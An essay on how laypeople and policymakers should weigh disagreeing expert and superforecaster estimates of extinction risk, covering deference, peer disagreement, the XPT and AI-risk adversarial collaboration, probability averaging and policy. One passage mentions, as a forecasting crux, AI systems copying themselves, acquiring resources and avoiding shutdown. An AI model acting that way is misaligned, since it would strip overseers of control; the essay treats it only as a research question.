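Philosophers disagree about what a layperson should do with their own opinion once they have found a more reliable expert. On Linda Zagzebski's account of authority, the expert's belief is a reason that replaces the layperson's other reasons rather than being added to them. She adapts the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and the best argument for it is that always deferring can make the layperson more accurate than deferring only sometimes. If an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a layperson is right on 60%, with independent errors, they will disagree on 44% of questions, and the expert will be right on 73% of those. A layperson who always defers will be right 80% of the time, while one who trusts their own judgement in half of the disagreements will be right 70% of the time.

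Jennifer Lackey thinks an expert's opinion is evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. Her main objection to letting it replace one's own reasons is that this leaves people defenceless against a bad authority. If a trusted religious leader announces that some group of people deserves to die, a follower who has set aside all their own reasons has no grounds for objecting. Zagzebski's defenders can answer that the announcement proves the leader was no authority, but the follower can only see this by using the reasons they were supposed to set aside. Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers who explain and guide but leave the judgement to the listener.

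The numbers in the accuracy argument also give some support to weighing one's own opinion alongside the expert's. When the expert and the layperson agree, they are right 86% of the time, and when they disagree, the expert is right 73% of the time. A layperson who ignores their own opinion will be 80% confident in both cases, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. In practice the gain from weighing is small, and only people who know how reliable they are benefit. Someone who overrates their own judgement would do better to defer completely.

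Replacement is therefore sensible for narrow technical questions, such as whether a laboratory could make a particular virus, where experts know far more than laypeople and a layperson's hunch is worth almost nothing. It doesn't work for the probability of extinction, because a person must first know who the authority is, and two groups with some claim to be the authority have given answers that differ by a factor of six. Under Lackey's approach, the listener would at least examine the reasons each group gives.

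In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi rejects even a presumption in favour of experts. He argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases. This is too strong as a general claim, because people can share a bias and still differ greatly in accuracy, as experts and laypeople did in the British COVID-19 survey. His conclusion is more plausible for questions on which nobody has been corrected, such as the chance of extinction.

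### When equals disagree

A specialist who disagrees with a superforecaster faces a different problem from a layperson, because both are well informed and neither has an obvious reason to defer to the other. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally likely to be right about a question. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, and that neither may assume the other made the mistake just because they disagree.

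Adam Elga defends the same conclusion by imagining two equally good judges of close horse races who each give their own verdict extra weight. After a long series of disagreements, each could conclude that they had been right more often, and were therefore the better judge, without ever seeing a photograph of the finish.

Thomas Kelly objects that meeting halfway ignores the evidence that the two people were arguing about. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, but one person reads it correctly and the other misreads it as 80%. If both move to 50%, the careful reader has abandoned a correct answer, yet meeting halfway implies that both are now equally reasonable. In Kelly's view, what people should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on everyone's opinion of it, so someone who has reasoned well may adjust their estimate less than someone who hasn't. This is hard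 to apply because people who have reasoned badly usually think they have reasoned well.

The equal short-run scores in the XPT suggest treating superforecasters and specialists as peers, at least initially. But Elga allows an exception that may apply to them. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions. Once someone sets those questions aside, they may have no basis for judging an opponent equally reliable. Specialists and superforecasters also disagree on connected questions, such as how fast technology transforms societies and how far anyone should trust a long theoretical argument. Each side could use the exception to dismiss the other, and an outsider would still not know which side was right to do so.

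Most of the debate about how modest people should be in general about their own beliefs has been among writers interested in effective altruism. Gregory Lewis, a physician who has worked on biological risks, defends a strong form of modesty. He distinguishes a person's own impression of a question from what they should believe all things considered. He argues that people should base the latter on the balance of opinion among those most likely to know, and give their own impression no extra weight for being their own. If a hundred equally capable people reach a hundred different answers, none of them has reason to expect their own to be the best. Lewis still wants people to form and report their own impressions, because a group in which everyone repeated the consensus would learn nothing new.

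Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that people can often tell when a consensus is unreliable by looking at incentives. He wouldn't try to outguess the market price of a large company's shares, because anyone who spots an error there can profit by correcting it. But he thought some economics bloggers understood Japanese monetary policy better than the Bank of Japan, whose officials would not get rich by getting it right. He also argued that rules telling people to defer are hardest on those who are right, since cranks ignore them. Yudkowsky is among the people most worried about AI, so deferring would mean giving up most of his estimate of the risk. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, though it doesn't refute it.

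The views of both specialists and superforecasters on existential risk look poor by Yudkowsky's own test. Specialists who are too worried in 2026 and superforecasters who are too calm won't lose their jobs or reputations over it in 2100. This weakens the case for deferring to either group, but it doesn't strengthen the case for trusting an outsider's own guess, because events won't correct that either.

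### Four months of discussion without convergence

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the first full report on the XPT, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" among participants, even though they had four months and the organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments. If the participants had followed Christensen and Elga, their estimates should have converged.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann: rational people cannot disagree if they start from identical prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. But real people seldom start from the same priors, so they can still disagree when they interpret new evidence in the same way. Suppose a sceptic gives a danger odds of 1 to 1,000, a worried person gives it 1 to 4, and they find evidence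 that both think doubles the odds. The sceptic's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and the worried person's rises from 20% to 33%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 33, even though they agree completely about the evidence.

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They write that the result would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence like ideal reasoners, but makes more sense if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when a later outcome was less likely to embarrass them. The extreme long-range forecasts of the participants most worried about AI fit this explanation. But it is hard to distinguish from the explanation based on different priors, because someone with a firm prior and someone who avoids unwelcome evidence both end up near where they started.

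### The adversarial collaboration

Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation, that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and could not absorb them while answering dozens of other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a project that could test this. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes eight weeks of work in April and May 2023 by 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community. Everyone read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant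 31.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked sceptics and people concerned about AI risk to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion. From the start of the project to the end, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Not all of this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

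Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. One reader of the summary did notice that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out that group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. The groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI able to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

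The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions with answers due by about 2030 that would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Answers to most questions about AI capabilities, and to questions about AI's economic effects in the next few years, were expected to narrow it even less.

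No crux could have been expected to narrow the gap much more. A consistent forecaster can't predict the direction in which they will change their mind. A sceptic who expected the next seven years of evidence to take them to 5% should already be at 5%. So if two people agree on how likely each answer to any question is, they should expect learning the answer to leave the gap between them unchanged on average. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the short term, so they had little reason to expect short-term developments to resolve their disagreement.

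The cruxes showed what each group would find persuasive. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Answering one group's questions would often leave the other unmoved. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to be because people trust their peers to notice new information than because they want to conform. In either case, following peers makes opinions within a group correlated.

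Some of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics put the total chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. The concerned group expected 2045 to be the year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

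The rest of the disagreement came from differences in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. Another reader suggested that the concerned group may have relied on these arguments out of necessity rather than preference, because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas someone who predicts continuity can point to the record.

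### Does study cause concern?

If studying the arguments about AI were enough to worry careful people, these sceptics should have become worried. They were capable, put in the equivalent of two working weeks, and understood the other side's views. One reader of the institute's summary concluded from their steadiness that the argument for worry was probably wrong, since long arguments about the future usually are and this one hadn't persuaded good forecasters. He said he would have thought differently if the superforecasters had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%.

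The sceptics' median stayed near 0.1%, so at most five of the 11 can have moved to a much higher figure. If the arguments persuaded 80% of the people who examined them, and each person decided independently, there would be about a 1% chance of so few being persuaded. If the arguments persuaded 30%, the chance would be 92%. The collaboration is therefore good evidence that two weeks of study doesn't alarm most sceptics of this kind, but it doesn't show that study alarms nobody. The organisers also picked these people because they disagreed with the concerned group, and people who had never formed a view might be easier to persuade.

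We should test superforecasters' resistance in the same way as specialists' agreement. Superforecasters distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, so most of them would have kept their view whether this argument was good or bad. If they had a 95% chance of keeping it if the argument was bad and an 80% chance if it was good, their resistance shifts the odds against the argument by a factor of only 1.2. Their distrust has probably served them well on ordinary questions, but it would fail on a danger that people can recognise only by reasoning about it in advance. The two camps disagree about whether AI is such a danger.

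The concerned participants hardly changed their minds either, so if the failure to persuade counts against their arguments, it counts similarly against the sceptics'. Such stubbornness is common when scholars collaborate with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in these projects. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated. Those researchers had experiments to argue about, whereas the participants in the AI project were discussing an event up to 77 years away.

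The sceptics said that real demonstrations of the dangerous abilities predicted by the theory would change their minds. LEAP's superforecasters later raised their ratings of AI's importance without any organised attempt to persuade them, which is consistent with that claim. Superforecasters apparently learn about AI much more readily from events than from other people's arguments. Most specialists reached their estimates of extinction largely through argument, because there have been no events to learn from, so a superforecaster could study everything the specialists have read and still not share their concern.

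## Combining the estimates and deciding what to do with them

An outsider who thinks that specialists and superforecasters both know something relevant may want to combine their estimates into a single figure. In the XPT, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. The mean of these two figures is 3.5%. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 2.5%.

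### Two ways to average

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 6% means odds of 0.06/0.94, or 0.0638, and 1% means odds of 0.0101. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the combined odds are

√(0.0638 × 0.0101) ≈ 0.0254

Dividing 0.0254 by 1.0254 turns this back into a probability, 2.48%.

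The plain average is correct if exactly one group has the right figure and the outsider thinks each equally likely to be that group. The overall chance of extinction is then half of 6% plus half of 1%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener knows too little to choose between them. (Averaging log odds is another name for taking the geometric mean of the odds.)

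The geometric mean makes more sense if both figures are rough readings of the same evidence. People who misjudge a small risk tend to be off by some factor, and 2.5% differs from both 1% and 6% by a factor of about 2.5. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether the outsider adjusts the estimates for new evidence before or after combining them. If some news multiplies everyone's odds of extinction by ten, the geometric mean comes to 20% either way, but the plain average comes to 24% if the adjustment comes first and 27% if it comes second.

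On the other hand, the geometric means of a risk's parts may not add up to the geometric mean of the whole, whereas plain averages always do. Suppose the specialists' 6% consisted of 5% from AI and 1% from everything else, and the superforecasters' 1% consisted of 0.1% from AI and 0.9% from everything else. Combining the AI figures gives 0.72% and combining the others gives 0.95%, for a total of 1.67%, but combining the two overall estimates gave 2.48%.

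The geometric mean is also much more sensitive to very low answers. If the superforecasters had said 0.01%, the plain average would fall only from 3.5% to 3%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.25%. This sensitivity helps if the low figure reflects real knowledge, but it is a serious fault if the figure reflects carelessness. A single answer of zero makes the combined figure zero, whatever everyone else answers, and a few XPT participants did answer zero.

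The geometric mean has done slightly better than the plain average in tests on ordinary questions, though none of these questions was much like extinction. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this advantage in 2014 with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for the plain average, when recent forecasts counted for more. When all forecasts counted equally, the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting made more difference than the choice of average.

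A further step, called extremizing, pushes the combined figure away from 50%. According to Paal, in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, the Good Judgment Project's best forecasts came from small teams of superforecasters whose combined answers the organisers had extremized. The organisers gave more weight to people who had good records and updated often, and the result beat the combined forecast of all participants by 10%. The reasoning is that each person holds only part of the evidence and so answers more cautiously than the group's combined evidence warrants. This doesn't apply to people who share most of their evidence. Extremizing also always lowers the estimate of a small risk. Raising the combined odds of 0.0254 to the power of 1.5, a plausible setting for geopolitical questions, would turn 2.5% into 0.4%. That is lower than either group's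 figure, and nothing in the evidence on existential risk justifies the reduction.

The method of averaging can determine an analysis's headline result. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty about the steps leading to it spans several orders of magnitude. Bates emphasises that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but that doesn't mean the overall risk is low. If there were a 60% chance that the risk was almost zero and a 40% chance that it was 10%, the risk would probably be below 3%, but the overall chance of catastrophe would be 4%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the 4%, because expected deaths depend on it. Readers objected to the essay's use of the geometric mean, and Bates accepted in the online discussion that there was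 a reasonable argument for simple means too.

### Whether to count the groups equally

An outsider who trusts one group more can give it more weight in the geometric mean by raising each group's odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results, as in 0.0638^0.75 × 0.0101^0.25.

| Method | Equal weights | Specialists count three times as much | Superforecasters count three times as much |
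|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.5% | 4.75% | 2.25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

Equal weights fit the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions. Someone who thinks that most of the danger comes from rapid progress in AI might give the specialists more weight, because they forecast that progress better. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that anyone who uses these figures for AI should use the superforecasters', because trained forecasters did better than domain experts in past research. But they wrote in 2024, before the tournament's first scores, which showed no such advantage.

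The public's answer should probably be left out of the calculation because it depends so heavily on the survey's answer format. Adding the college graduates' 5% as a third estimate would give a plain average of 4% and a geometric mean of 3.1%. Using the 1 in 15 million that the graduates gave on the other answer scale would lower the plain average to 2.3% and the geometric mean to 0.035%, a drop in the geometric mean by a factor of about 90.

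### When it matters whom to trust

Suppose a measure would reduce the risk of extinction by 1% of its current level. With a world population of 8 billion, it would save an expected 0.8 million lives on the superforecasters' estimate and 4.8 million on the specialists'. If governments would pay $1 million for each life they expected to save, the measure would be worth up to $0.8 trillion or $4.8 trillion. The choice of whom to trust would therefore affect the decision only if the measure cost between those two amounts. That choice may also matter less than how well the measure works. Nobody can say very precisely how much a new treaty or a better vaccine factory would reduce the risk of extinction. If the reduction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected benefit would change by a factor of ten, while switching from one group's estimate to the other's would change it by a factor of six.

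Estimates of total risk are an awkward starting point for such calculations because they already account for the precautions that forecasters expect people to take. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that humanity would certainly deflect. The forecast risk would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect the asteroid.

The choice of group matters more when ranking threats against each other. The XPT's AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and its nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear one at 8%. The superforecasters put these chances at 2.13% and 4%. A donor who wants to prevent the more likely catastrophe would therefore choose AI on the specialists' figures and nuclear weapons on the superforecasters'. A donor who cares only about extinction would choose AI on either group's figures, because both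 thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it.

The case for very expensive policies can also depend on whose estimate is right. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of national income people should give up each year to reduce a one-time risk of extinction from AI about a decade away. In his main example, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. He values an American life at $10 million, in line with US government practice, and gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is 15.8% of national income a year if the risk is 1%, 8.3% if it is 0.5%, and zero if it is 0.1%. With his other assumptions unchanged, his equation implies that spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%.

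The XPT's median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100, 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, can fall on either side of that line. If every decade carries the same risk, the specialists' estimate is about 0.39% a decade, which would justify spending more than 5% of national income. The superforecasters' is about 0.05%, which would justify spending nothing. But if the whole danger falls within a single decade, as Jones assumes, even the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify spending about 5%. Knowing when the danger will come could therefore settle how much to spend, even if we don't know which group is right. The effectiveness of spending matters as much. Jones finds that with a 1% risk, it would be best to spend nothing if spending were five times less effective than he assumes. He also ran 10 million simulations with a range of assumptions. Spending nothing was best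 in a third of them, although the optimal amount averaged 8.1% of national income.

Sometimes caution means losing lives instead of money. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching an AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since without it everyone now alive will die anyway. He assumes that a successful launch would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, and calculates how long to wait while research makes the launch safer. According to his tables, if the risk starts at 1%, it is best to launch at once unless research removes 99% of the remaining risk every year. If the risk starts at 5% and research halves it every year, the best delay is about seven months.

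In this model, a fivefold difference in the estimated risk changes the launch date by less than a year. Bostrom's decision to count only people already alive matters far more, since he notes that his earlier work, which counted future generations, could justify very long delays. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

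### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A government may restrict people's freedom only for reasons it can explain to them, and a bare probability explains nothing.
2. A forecaster can support a probability with a record of similar events, a reliable theory of how the event would happen, or a personal record of good forecasts.
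3. Extinction from AI has no record of similar events.
4. Nobody has a reliable theory of how it would happen.
5. Nobody's personal record shows skill at judging such rare events.
6. Governments therefore cannot use these probabilities to justify restrictive policies.

The first premise comes from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It applies most strongly where a policy's costs are large and fall unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from these models. The premise doesn't apply to charities or companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private decision-makers using forecasts.

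On the fourth premise, they accept that physics provides such a theory for asteroid impacts, but not for AI. People have tried to model when AI will match human abilities by assuming that it needs roughly as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroid impacts, and it doesn't settle whether humans would lose control of such a system.

Without a record or a theory, forecasters have to guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the guesses in the XPT vary widely. A quarter of the AI specialists put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Specialists therefore disagree with one another by much more than the typical specialist disagrees with the typical superforecaster.

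Narayanan and Kapoor support the fifth premise with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion questions to show reliably with Brier scores that the other forecaster is better. With logarithmic scores, it would still take about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating very small risks.

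The thought experiment makes detection look harder than it has to be, because only one in a hundred of its questions concerns an event that the second forecaster would misjudge. A tester could instead ask only about very unlikely events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, each with a true chance of one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, and that result is about 20 times as likely under the true figure as under the forecaster's. So testers can find out whether a person exaggerates small risks in general, but they still can't find out whether that person exaggerates the risk of extinction. That inability is enough to support the fifth premise.

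Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They think a high estimate has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. They also argue that forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate, because a logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. This second argument is weaker, because a forecaster can report a higher number without exaggerating. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9% should report 2%, which is higher than 0.1% but still their honest overall probability.

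### Refusing to give a number

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid relying on some estimate. Suppose a measure costs $2 trillion and would reduce the risk of extinction by 1% of its current level, and governments value each life at $1 million. The measure is worth the money if the risk is above 2.5%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official has ever written down a figure. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that deserve little confidence, but in practice a government that did so would be treating the risk as zero.

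In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger makes a similar point about debates in the US Congress. He says people who discuss AI policy there already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but seldom give a starting figure. If they did, others could say whether they were more or less worried and explain why. He compares this with surveys of economic forecasters, which have tracked expected inflation and growth since the 1960s.

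Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. If a government rejects a ban because it cannot justify the ban to the people affected, that decision is not an estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they think it fair to examine reasons why the estimates might be too high more closely than reasons why they might be too low.

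This answer works for measures with few drawbacks, but it doesn't help a government choose between burdensome restrictions and a possible disaster. A policy that is worth having when the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one of their readers objected, it is hard to be confident of that while holding that nobody can estimate the risk. Their request that forecasters publish their reasons is easier to defend, because officials can then judge whether those reasons are good enough for the decision they face.

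### What officials do with estimates

Officials do not always take such numbers literally. While she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for someone whose estimate was about a thousandth of hers. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then treat as vague fears again.

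Governments also make limited use of forecasters who have proved their skill on ordinary questions. Paal reports that the US intelligence agencies have not adopted the methods that won their own forecasting tournament. Cost doesn't fully explain this, since a Norwegian defence institute collected 465,673 predictions from 1,375 people over three years for less than half the cost of one researcher's work for a year, not counting the participants' time. A bigger obstacle is that questions precise enough to score often miss what a minister needs to know. Karger adds that policymakers can hardly rely on an unexplained number from strangers recruited online, and that they find it easier to use an analyst's account of what might happen and why.

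US agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more when they write safety rules. They can multiply that value by a probability of death when the probability comes from a long record, as it does for road accidents. If they used a 1% or 6% probability of extinction in the same formula, the result would look just as official, but nobody has a comparable record to support it.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

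In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the surgeon may know the chance of dying on the operating table, but the patient decides whether to accept it. Similarly, specialists in existential risk can judge whether a virus would spread, how a safety measure works and, less reliably, how likely a disaster is. This knowledge gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should accept or what those people should give up to avoid it.

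Bostrom's results depend heavily on such preferences. He calculates that launching a superintelligent AI would raise people's average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. This calculation counts 1,400 years of life as worth 35 times as much as 40 years. He accepts that few people would take a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, and some of his later models allow for this reluctance. Someone who refuses that coin flip is not making a forecasting error, and a superforecaster is no better placed than they are to decide whether they should take it.

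People also differ in what they stand to lose. Suppose a successful launch would add only 20 years to everyone's life. A launch would then raise the life expectancy of someone with 10 years left if its chance of killing everyone was below about 67%, but for someone with 60 years left, the chance would have to be below 25%. No forecast can settle how to weigh one person's interests against the other's. Jones points out that AI companies' decisions impose risks on everybody else, and asks whether governments should tax the chips used to build AI and spend the money on safety research, which is partly a question about who should pay.

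How much future generations should count is another question of this kind. In Jones's model, counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of national income, a bigger change than doubling the risk makes. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the immense value of the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Such analysis gives the public some indirect influence, since economists infer the value of a life largely from the risks people accept for money, for example in dangerous jobs.

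The case for wider participation, which Cremer and Kemp have urged, doesn't depend on the public being good at forecasting. An official could learn the public's values without using its forecasts by telling people to assume that the risk is 1%, asking what they would give up to halve it, and then repeating the question with a risk of 6%. The answers might still depend on the wording, as the graduates' estimates of extinction risk did, so it would be better to ask people who have had time to discuss the question than to rely on a quick survey.
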